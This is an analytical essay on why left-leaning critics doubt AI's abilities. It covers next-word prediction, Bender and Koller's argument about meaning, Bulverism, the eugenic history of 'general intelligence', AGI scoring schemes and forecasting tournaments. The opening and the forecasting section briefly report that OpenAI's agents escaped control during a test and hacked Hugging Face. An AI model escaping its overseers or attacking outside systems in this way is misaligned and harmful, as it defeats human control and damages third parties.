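The political pattern also changed within months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The left-wing magazine The Nation then published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which called for fear and aggressive regulation. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Day (2026) described a growing consensus among his fellow conservatives that such fears are foolish. Someone can dismiss AI's dangers while believing in its abilities, so the two sides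 did not simply change places. But The Nation would have been unlikely to publish Futrelle's article if left-wing politics produced a fixed denial of AI's power.

Day's article also shows how to treat a source one distrusts. He lists several reasons for a conservative to ignore the liberal columnist Ezra Klein, then agrees with Klein about AI because of what the agents did.

### What can next-word prediction produce?

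Critics infer that a language model can't reason or do skilled work because it writes by predicting one word after another. This follows only if no system trained to predict text could acquire those abilities.

Kagan-Kans disputes that premise. He argues that predicting text across a vast range of cases may force a model to represent the things the text describes. For example, a model could memorise a printed multiplication table, but it would need some way of multiplying to complete sums it has never seen. He adds that calling models autocomplete leaves out the later training, in which developers reward good answers. He also says that people who think humans are unique must show that the brain isn't doing something similar. That last point is weak, because a lack of proof about brains is not evidence about machines.

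In Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, Gita Jackson replies that simple maths stays simple even when done billions of times, and objects that Kagan-Kans offers no evidence of internal representations. The first reply fails because a chess program also performs only simple operations, yet it beats grandmasters. The second is a fair criticism of the essay, but such evidence exists. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that suited that position. This shows that next-step prediction can produce a model of a simple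 world, but not how much a chatbot has learned about the real world.

Kagan-Kans compares the critics' reasoning to climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, but it matters because it absorbs infrared radiation, which nitrogen and oxygen do not. People who dismiss carbon dioxide as "only 0.04 percent" of the atmosphere, or a language model because it "only predicts the next word", describe a mechanism without examining its effects. This part of the comparison is an argument on the merits, but it becomes guilt by association when he adds that the critics are following a pattern the right set 20 years ago.

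The comparison also leaves out who is making the claims, which favours the critics. University scientists raised the alarm about the climate, and companies with products to protect paid people to cast doubt on their warnings. In AI, the companies make the largest claims, and Kagan-Kans says that doubt is strongest in and around universities. Someone who always trusted academics over companies would have been right about the climate and would now doubt the companies' claims about AI.

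### Doubts that come from linguistics

Kagan-Kans traces the autocomplete view to Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots". Her main argument is older. She and the linguist Alexander Koller set it out in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), and it concerns the difference between form and meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

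M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I the set of things people intend to communicate, so M is a set of pairs, each matching an expression with an intention. To understand someone is to recover the intention from the expression. The argument then runs:

1. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
2. Expressions alone do not reveal which intentions they go with.
3. A model therefore cannot learn meaning from that data.

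Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people on separate desert islands who exchange messages by undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and then cuts in to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk. But when the other person faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say because it has never seen a stick.

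None of the premises in this argument is about capitalism or the tech industry, and the argument would be just as strong or weak if Bender admired both. Kagan-Kans agrees that her view comes from her work in linguistics. Politics might explain why left-wing magazines adopted her view, but by his account it doesn't explain how Bender, the most influential sceptic, reached it.

The first premise no longer fits many current models, which developers also train on images and reward for writing programs that run correctly. Bender and Koller allowed that data connecting words to the world might make a difference, so the dispute is now whether this data is of the right kind. The story of the bear is also a prediction about behaviour, which people can test by giving a model unfamiliar practical problems.

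Kagan-Kans objects that Bender's claim is about what is possible "in principle", so no improvement in the models could ever count against it. If a model gives good advice, a defender of the claim can answer that it did so without grasping meaning. That is acceptable in a thesis about the nature of meaning, but a hospital can't use such a thesis to predict whether a model will summarise its records accurately. Readers who cite it as proof that AI is useless are making a claim about capabilities that it doesn't support.

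### Explaining the critics

Kagan-Kans's best explanation for the scepticism, which involves no dishonesty, is that people on the left tend to listen to academics and distrust companies, so they hear mostly from sceptics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at the University of Cambridge, told him that researchers who expected rapid progress had disproportionately moved to industry, partly because their work needed expensive computing power. Those who stayed in universities were therefore more sceptical on average. Slow peer review gave other researchers a reason to leave, since a paper may appear only after newer models have replaced the ones it studied.

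This is a selection effect, and Kagan-Kans concludes that it has probably made industry too optimistic and academia too sceptical. He gives no figures, but someone could check by surveying researchers before and after they change jobs. The survey could show whether companies attract people who are already optimists or whether people become optimists after they arrive, which could be because of their salaries, their colleagues, or what they learn from unreleased systems.

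Dean Ball, who until recently helped write the White House's AI policy, offers a less charitable explanation. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes him as saying that world-changing AI "breaks this load-bearing conception of the tech industry as vapid and superficial". Ball thinks many on the left also need to see the industry's people as thieves. On this theory, they reject evidence of AI's abilities because accepting it would force them to give up much of what they believe about Silicon Valley.

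Wishful thinking of this kind is possible, but Ball's theory fits some of the facts badly. People can consistently believe both that AI is powerful and that its makers took other people's writing without permission. Sanders and many others on the left already combine fear of AI with hostility to its owners. The doubts also extend well beyond people who despise the industry, and Ball would need a different explanation for those others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, quotes Ball's own impression that most governments and civil society groups in middle-ranking powers think AI is "hitting a wall". Mowshowitz adds that many people in the White House want this to be true.

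Even if Ball is right about some critics, his theory doesn't show that AI can do anything they deny.

### Bulverism

C. S. Lewis, the British writer and Christian apologist, gave the name "Bulverism" to explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are. He named it after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver, who as a boy hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man", and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone.

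Lewis compares the proper method to checking whether a man has as much money in the bank as he thinks. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he says the only way to find out is to work through the sum. If the sum is wrong, one can then ask whether wishful thinking caused the mistake. A comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes his remark that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes.

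Kagan-Kans mostly follows Lewis's order, arguing that the autocomplete view is mistaken before he explains its popularity. Ball's remark explains a denial without showing that it is mistaken, although a remark quoted in a newsletter may leave out arguments he has made elsewhere. AI's critics also explain their opponents' views without showing that those views are mistaken. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech, which doesn't identify any error in his reasoning.

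The journalist Jesse Singal's *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques* shows how hard the rule is to keep. Singal begins with evidence. He had the AI model Claude make a slide presentation and a small application, and found the experience indistinguishable from hiring someone. Those are small tasks, but he could judge the results. He then claims that anyone who doesn't think the technology is revolutionary is either "intentionally obtuse" or unqualified to judge, which leaves no room for an informed person to disagree.

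In his follow-up, *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, Singal says that Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna let moral outrage affect their view of AI's usefulness. He admits to the same fault, saying he thought Bender's advice to ask a librarian instead of a chatbot was so silly that he underrated what librarians do. His admission is better evidence that annoyance distorts judgement than his claim about Bender and Hanna is, because he knows what he was thinking.

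### Is the money evidence that AI works?

Kagan-Kans argues that the view of AI as "spicy autocomplete" can't explain the trillions of dollars invested in it, the data centres under construction, or AI companies' revenues, which he says have grown five- to tenfold a year. He says the critics need a second theory to explain away the money, and that *The AI Con* supplies it.

The critics argue that large technology companies have reason to promote one great opportunity after another, whether or not each is real. A speaker in Salon (2026) explains that investors value shares in a growing company far more highly than shares in one that has stopped growing, so executives who hold stock gain personally from a story about growth. Their companies can also use highly valued shares to buy other firms without spending cash.

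Heavy investment in a technology is weak evidence that it works if investors would often fund one that doesn't. Suppose the probability of heavy investment is 0.9 for a technology that does what its makers claim and 0.6 for one that doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the investment raises the estimated probability that the technology works from 0.30 to only 0.39. The blood-testing company Theranos raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a device that did not work. A bubble can also form around a technology that works. Internet shares crashed in 2000, but internet use kept growing.

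Revenue is better evidence than investment because customers can find out what they are buying. But Nilay Patel, a technology journalist quoted in Willison (2026), says AI companies spend more on their products than they earn from them, so some customers may be paying less than the service costs to provide. Popularity is even weaker evidence. Millions of people read horoscopes, and a chatbot can seem to understand its users when it doesn't.

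Layoffs are also ambiguous evidence of what AI can do. Singal treats them as a sign that AI can do the work. Doctorow says that bosses are replacing productive workers with AI that does the job badly, a claim Kagan-Kans finds close to contradictory. But managers can dismiss people because they believe a false sales pitch. Hayes, in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, opens an interview by asking what happens when a technology "doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world".

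Several observations would help to separate the two explanations:

| What to look at | If AI does useful work | If the money is the con |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who start paying the full cost | Most stay | Most leave |
| Firms that replaced staff with AI | Output and quality hold up | Quality falls, or the firms rehire |
| Buyers who can measure the results | They buy more | They are the first to stop |
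| A crash in AI companies' shares | People go on using the products | Use falls along with the shares |

The answer may differ between uses of AI. In programming, it is already very hard to maintain that AI's abilities are fake, since people can run the code. Whether investors have paid too much is still an open question. Evans (2026) notes in *15 February 2026* that investors were worrying both that AI spending would not pay off and that AI would upend other industries. Both could happen if AI works well but competition keeps its makers' profits low.

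### Replies from the left

The technology journalist Brian Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026). He calls Transformer an "effective altruist AI newsletter" and wonders whether people accuse the left of ignorance because they want to change the terms of the debate. Both remarks are arguments from origins. A newsletter's sympathies might affect which essays it publishes, so they are a reason to look for left-wing writing that Kagan-Kans left out. They don't show that he misread what he quoted, or that the autocomplete view is correct.

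Merchant's main reply is political. He points to polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to successful campaigns against data centres, and to support for the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023. This is good evidence that left-wing criticism of AI is popular, but it could be popular even if Kagan-Kans is right that left-wing writers underrate the technology.

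Merchant is a counterexample to the broader charge. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, he says he would not call AI useless and that there is little dispute that it can write code. In *On Refusing AI*, he describes a new kind of protest whose participants say "we have seen what it can do" and ask whether they want it at all. People who refuse AI on those grounds are not denying its abilities.

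Jackson's reply in Aftermath also shifts from the merits of the argument to its origins. It argues in part that a reasoning being could count the letters in "strawberry", which AI often fails to do. This is a real but narrow test. Language models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters, so they can miscount letters and still do well at tasks that don't depend on spelling. Jackson then endorses Merchant's view that most of this debate serves as advertising, at a time when Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Kagan-Kans had written his essay to help the companies, his point about prediction would still hold.

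Catherine Bracy, whose organisation TechEquity campaigns for AI regulation in California, largely accepts the political criticism. In *The Critics are Right*, she says that progressives can't offer a convincing programme for AI if they have already conceded that it is unimportant. She says that whether the doubters are wrong about the technology "doesn't really matter" politically, because AI is already changing society. Her argument gives the left a political reason to stop saying that AI is fake, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

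In an exchange with Singal, the journalist Osita Nwanevu said that whether AI can think matters, even politically, because it affects whether AI will be a tool for doctors or a doctor, and so how many jobs it will eliminate. Singal replied that AI's economic effect depends on whether it completes tasks competently, whatever happens inside it. Nwanevu is right that a tool and a replacement would have very different effects, but people can find out which one they have without defining thinking, by checking how often the system fails without supervision.

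### The case for distrust

Left-wing critics also have a respectable reason to doubt what the industry says. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who does not hold the autocomplete view, told Kagan-Kans that the tech sector has a credibility problem because it spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies that seem useless for producing anything. Diehl's *The AI Backlash is to be Expected* adds the empty virtual worlds of the metaverse, Theranos, and the office-rental company WeWork. Even an AI leader quoted by Willison attributes the public's hostility to a "crisis of trust" that goes back decades.

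This argument meets Vavova's requirement for an independent reason, because people can check what happened to cryptocurrency without first deciding what they think of AI. Its weakness is that "the tech sector" is a broad category. Most of the people who sold cryptocurrency don't train language models, so a developer's own record of claims and results would be a better guide.

AI leaders have made things worse by saying that their technology might destroy the world and then building it. Ó hÉigeartaigh says newcomers conclude that such people are either psychopaths or insincere. But the leaders may think, as some of them claim, that someone will build it anyway and that they would be more careful. That reasoning is convenient for them, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they believe it. Still, doubts about their sincerity undermine their warnings and forecasts much more than their test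 results.

Distrust is therefore a good reason to ignore a company's word, but not to conclude that its technology doesn't work. Diehl, who thinks the backlash is deserved, warns critics against drawing that conclusion. He says that denying AI has any uses confuses what is true with what ought to be true, since programmers and office workers plainly use it, even if some of their tasks are not worth doing.

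### The symmetry principle

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, objected that historians often explained false theories by their proponents' politics or religion, but treated true ones as if the evidence alone explained why people believed them. His symmetry principle requires sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. He also required them to apply the method to themselves.

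The dispute over relativity shows that people's motives don't reveal whether their scientific claims are right. Antisemitism helps to explain why Lenard rejected Einstein's theory. Arthur Eddington, who led one of the eclipse expeditions of 1919, was a Quaker and a pacifist who hoped that testing a theory from Berlin would help to reconcile British and German scientists after the war. Both men had motives unrelated to whether gravity bends starlight as Einstein predicted, and Eddington was right about the theory.

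Explaining two beliefs in the same way doesn't require judging them equally well supported, so Bloor's principle need not treat good and bad science as equals, as some philosophers complain it does. People's observations are also among the causes of their beliefs. The principle does conflict with one reading of Lewis, on which we should look for psychological causes only after finding an error. Bloor would also look for them where there was no error.

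Both camps in the AI debate break this rule. Kagan-Kans describes the doubters' social world at length, but apart from his remark about sorting, he treats belief in AI mainly as a response to what it can do. Critics have done the reverse. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) presents fear of AI as an outgrowth of a "just plain weird" techno-optimist culture, and deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, accuses a prominent believer of "rank irrationalism". A symmetrical account would cover both what the doubters have seen and how salaries, friendships and the excitement of living at a turning point contribute to belief in AI. Kagan-Kans grants that the autocomplete view was perhaps defensible in 2023, when chatbots were "more toy than tool", so some critics may have formed their opinion from good evidence and kept it after the evidence went out of date. A believer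 who relies on a company's demonstration has poor evidence of a different kind. Either would learn more by giving a current model a task whose result they can check.

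## Does the history of "general intelligence" affect what AI tests measure?

Someone who checks a model's answers still has to decide what they are evidence of. A model that solves a set of puzzles may be good at reasoning, good only at puzzles of that type, or good at neither if the answers were in its training data. People often describe such results as signs of "general intelligence", a concept that critics trace to eugenics and race science. If that history has affected how researchers choose tests and label results, it could matter even when the measurements are careful.

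### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Suppose a teacher tests arithmetic with ten word problems in English, and a girl who has just arrived from Brazil solves four. When the teacher translates the problems into Portuguese, the girl solves nine. The first score accurately recorded what she did, but it measured her English as well as her arithmetic.

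During the First World War, psychologists gave intelligence tests to about 1.75 million US Army recruits. One question asked whether Crisco was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food. It is a cooking fat, which many recent immigrants had no reason to know. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham, a eugenicist, used the results to argue that "Nordic" Europeans were more intelligent than other immigrants. He withdrew the argument in 1930 because of two problems that would have been flaws whatever his views on race: the tests had partly measured familiarity with English, and he had relied on totals that combined tests of different things.

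A test that works for people may also fail for machines. Bender and Hanna (2023) give the example of the bar exam in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, an episode of their podcast. The exam checks whether aspiring lawyers have the knowledge they need, and people who pass have usually picked up related skills along the way, such as following a client's story. A language model that passes may lack those skills, so its pass is weaker evidence that it could practise law.

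### The g factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern the "positive manifold". Spearman attributed it to a single hidden quantity, which he called g for "general intelligence".

One common way to estimate g is to find the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the component's share of the variation is:

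share = [1 + (K − 1)r] / K

Ten tests with pairwise correlations of 0.4 give a share of (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46 percent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the typical share for people at 40 to 60 percent. The formula depends only on the number of tests and their correlations, so any ten quantities with the same correlations would give 46 percent, even if they had nothing to do with minds.

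Spearman's followers and rivals were close to the eugenics movement, and he shared some of its hopes. In 1912 he and Bernard Hart imagined an official yearly record of every child's intelligence, with a minimum score for the right to vote or have children. In France, Alfred Binet had devised tests to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman adapted these tests in the United States to identify "feeble-minded" people, whom they wanted to stop from having children. When Virginia sterilised Carrie Buck, with the Supreme Court's approval, the evidence against her included a score from Terman's version. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, connects this history with AI, suggesting for example that people fear superintelligence partly because they equate intelligence with dominance.

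### Is g a thing?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case against g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused its defenders of "reification", treating an abstraction as a thing. As an example, he noted that his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the distance between galaxies had all increased over the same years. These measures would correlate strongly and have a large first principal component, but no hidden general quantity made them all grow. Gould added that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had described the same kind of test scores using several separate abilities and no g.

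Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, replied that Gould had misunderstood them. Arthur Jensen said that g was a theoretical construct like those in other sciences, which scientists judge by what it explains and predicts. John Carroll objected that Thurstone's separate abilities correlate with one another, so a general factor reappears when researchers analyse them. (Jensen was notorious for arguing that genes partly explain racial differences in IQ. That is a reason to check what he wrote about race, but it doesn't affect his point about constructs.)

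They also had evidence that g does not depend on one particular test. As Krakauer reports, researchers have found the positive manifold in many populations, and independently designed test batteries give estimates of g that correlate above 0.95. The estimates also predict educational attainment, job performance and health.

This shows that g is a stable and useful summary, but not that it has a single cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that test scores will correlate without any general ability if each test draws on many small mental processes and the tests share some of them. Abilities may also help one another grow, as reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. Krakauer therefore distinguishes "psychometric g", a statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a real capacity that would explain it. Gould's objection applies only to psychological g. It is a statistical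 objection, so its merit doesn't depend on Spearman's views about eugenics.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes their experiments with GPT-4. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that it was an early, incomplete version of AGI. In one experiment GPT-4 drew a unicorn out of geometric shapes. Eisenstein writes in *A test of artificial intelligence* that the drawing only loosely resembled a unicorn, but that Bubeck saw in it an ability to apply rudimentary reasoning.

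*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, at first took its definition of intelligence from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement signed by 52 researchers and printed in the Wall Street Journal in December 1994. Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist, had drafted the statement in defence of *The Bell Curve*, in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that racial differences in average IQ are partly genetic. Mainstream scientists now reject that view. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna say they told Bubeck about the statement, and that he and his co-authors quickly removed the citation and the definition. They add that the revised paper gives a preliminary definition without citing any work from psychology or cognitive neuroscience to support it.

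The 1994 statement defined intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. That list doesn't mention race or heredity, and someone who had never heard of Gottfredson could have written it, so the definition's source doesn't make it a bad one. The source matters only if a reader accepts the definition because 52 psychologists endorsed it. Gottfredson wrote the text to support one side of a public quarrel and invited 131 researchers to sign it, so the signatures are weak evidence of what the profession independently thought. This is a sound argument from origins, but it only removes one reason for adopting the definition. It doesn't affect GPT-4's results, such as the unicorn it drew, which stayed the same after "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" changed its references.

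Better objections to "Sparks" don't depend on the history. On their podcast, Bender and Hanna complained that the paper didn't explain why its tests would reveal intelligence in a language model. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, wrote in Communications of the ACM that the paper's claim was so open to interpretation that a calculator might count as an early, incomplete AGI. The computer scientist Talia Ringer, in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), said that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena" and then makes over-the-top claims. A reader can likewise accept the experiments without accepting the AGI label.

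### "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the label precise by defining AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities.

CHC theory came from a century of factor analysis, a family of methods used to look for a few quantities underlying many correlated scores. The theory usually places g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points. A tester gives the AI tasks adapted from human tests, awards points for the narrow abilities it shows, and adds up the points, with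 a total of 100 counting as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
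| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old, so their scores are no guide to current AI, but they show how much a total can depend on its designers' choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes CHC theory from the decisions made in applying it to AI. The theory has the advantage that nobody devised it to flatter or embarrass language models. People later decided how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what score counts as AGI, and they did so with AI in mind. Those decisions need disclosure and scrutiny even if the theory is sound.

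The choice of abilities is one example. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from McGrew's earlier list of 16. McGrew's list includes touch and smell, which a robot builder might consider important. It also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, whereas the AGI score gives 10 points to each. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 61.

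A different kind of average can change the result much more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the idea that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every core ability, and compares several ways of combining the scores. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is an extreme way to penalise gaps. Because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, its geometric mean is zero. The same answers can therefore give GPT-5 a score of 57, 61 or 0.

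Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They say that other weights would be reasonable and that the total could mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. Even with the full profile, people can disagree about whether to call a system generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a Nature commentary in which four researchers argue that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent AI already exists, a view compatible with every score in the table.

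### Do a machine's abilities go together?

Psychologists can learn a lot from short tests because human abilities correlate. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits backwards will probably do fairly well on reasoning tests. But a simple computer program can reverse a million digits without being able to do anything else. Researchers therefore need evidence that these abilities also correlate in machines before they use a human test battery to judge a machine's general ability.

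There is some evidence of a general factor in language models' test scores. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For the 19 models with complete results on five of those benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 90 percent of the variation. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac had earlier found 66 percent in a sample of 591 models. Both figures are higher than is usual for people.

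But Gould's turtle example is a reason not to read too much into them. Developers have improved newer models in many ways at once, so scores on almost every benchmark rise together over time, as the turtle's weight and the price of cheese did. Krakauer also notes that models train on overlapping text and that developers work to raise scores on known benchmarks. When he looked only at models released after September 2024, the share fell to 64 percent on a battery of four benchmarks, although that sample contained only four models. Ilić and Gignac concluded that the evidence supports calling the common factor "achievement" rather than intelligence.

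### Values in the definition

Even with perfect statistics, researchers would still have to decide which abilities ought to count. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does, so anyone defining AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, but many definitions leave out physical tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They conceded that the models were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so their claim implied that those abilities mattered less.

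Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think such choices are unavoidable and open to legitimate disagreement. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a larger group that includes all three criticises researchers for presenting these choices as purely technical. The group also objects to vague definitions because they make results easy to exaggerate. As an example, it cites research that described a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination".

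These are good criticisms of definitions, but they don't make the underlying results subjective. Doctors have to judge which harms are worth preventing when they decide what blood pressure counts as unhealthy, but the reading on the gauge doesn't depend on that judgement.

The history of intelligence testing gives critics a reason to examine these choices. The Army's psychologists mistook knowledge of American groceries for intelligence, and the designers of an AI benchmark could mistake what their colleagues know for what everyone should know. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their sample questions are specific to English and not culturally neutral, so a developer in Nairobi could reasonably ask how the same model does in Swahili.

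### Does "intelligence" rest on race science?

Bender makes the stronger historical claim that human intelligence is "an ill-defined concept, based on race science" and on the idea that one number can represent a person's abilities. She cites Gould in support. In *The AI Con*, she and Hanna say that discussions of intelligence in people or machines are "race science all the way down", and that general intelligence cannot be measured.

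It is fair to call intelligence "ill-defined". Gignac and Szodorai write in *Defining intelligence* that psychologists have found it hard to agree on a definition. But the claim about origins is too sweeping. People distinguished quick learners from slow ones long before anyone measured IQ, and Spearman inferred g from correlations between test scores, which do not require a comparison of races. In 2007, Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition doesn't depend on IQ, though someone can object that it ignores whether the goals are any good. Not all psychologists accept the single number, either. John Horn, one of the three people CHC theory is named after, denied that g was real.

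Even if the concept of general intelligence came entirely from race science, it would not follow that nobody can measure it. That conclusion requires an argument about measurement, such as the one in Bender's encyclopedia article. She says that developers extrapolate from finite benchmarks when they claim that a model has a capability such as reasoning. Without a theory of how the model produces right answers, she argues, "reasoning" may describe how people interpret its output instead of what it does. This is a serious objection to any claim about reasoning that relies only on a benchmark score, even if the benchmark has no connection to psychology. Researchers can respond by testing the model on unfamiliar problems and examining its internal workings.

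### Eighty problems out of a hundred

Suppose an AI system solves 80 of the 100 problems in a mathematics test. It solves 68 of the 70 problems that require calculation, or 97 percent, but only 12 of the 30 that require a proof, or 40 percent.

| How the designer weights the problems | Total score |
|---|---|
| Every problem counts equally | 80% |
| Calculation and proof each count for half | 69% |
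| Proof counts for three quarters | 54% |

Suppose a historian discovers that the designer copied the mixture from an old school test, which included a lot of calculation in order to rank thousands of children quickly. This is a good reason to ask whether the **choice of tasks** suits the test's new purpose. It also casts doubt on the **weights**, because a mathematician who cares mainly about proofs would find 54 percent the more informative total. And if the company calls the total "general intelligence", the historian can ask how it justifies that **name** for a test of only mathematics.

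This history does not change the fact that the system solved 80 problems. An examiner might find an error in one of the 12 proofs, which would reduce the number to 79, but the examiner would not need to know who invented the test to find it.

One can separate criticism of the measurement from the argument from origins by leaving out the history. The criticisms that a test has too few proofs, or that a mathematics test cannot show general intelligence, don't depend on the history, and anyone can check them by setting more proofs or testing other abilities. The complaint that a eugenicist helped to invent the concept is only about the history, so by itself it has no bearing on what the system can do.

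By this standard, most of the good objections to "general intelligence" in AI are ordinary criticisms of measurement that people found with the help of history. Arguing from the concept's origins is legitimate when a developer cites its scientific history as a reason to trust the label, because critics may then ask whether that history justifies the trust.

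## Has a group's background predicted the accuracy of its AI forecasts?

A group's record of past forecasts shows how often it has been wrong, whereas someone who argues from the group's ancestry or income has to guess. Judging a source by its record is therefore the best legitimate use of its identity. Readers can check the record without following the technical arguments, as in Goldman's example of the eclipse.

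Researchers have scored several sets of AI forecasts for accuracy, but none of the exercises described here gave the AGI movement and its critics the same questions. The closest comparisons suggest that background affects what people forecast more than how accurate their forecasts are.

### What a fair comparison needs

A forecast is useful for this purpose if it names a date and an outcome that both sides would recognise. Someone also has to choose the questions before the answers arrive, because afterwards it is easy to pick those on which one's own side did well. Ideally, both groups answer the same questions and give probabilities, which allow a measure such as the Brier score:

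Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave an event, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 0.9 to something that happened scores 0.01, and one who gave it 0.1 scores 0.81. If both had given it 0.98, their scores would be identical and wouldn't help us decide which of them to trust.

Many public forecasts don't meet these conditions. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, rightly puts its predictions on the public record so that they can count later, but one of them is the vague prediction that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027. Since then, OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face, and readers will disagree about whether the prediction has already failed.

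Companies' forecasts can be just as vague. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before giving the forecast a probability of about 6 percent. Redwood works on AI safety and Anthropic presents itself as concerned with safety, so people with similar backgrounds can make very different forecasts.

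### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute came close to a fair comparison with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of discussion, and the organisers rewarded explanations that helped other people forecast better. The two groups did not converge on most of the risks, although Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that they should have converged on good predictions.

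By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the organisers reported the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
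| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

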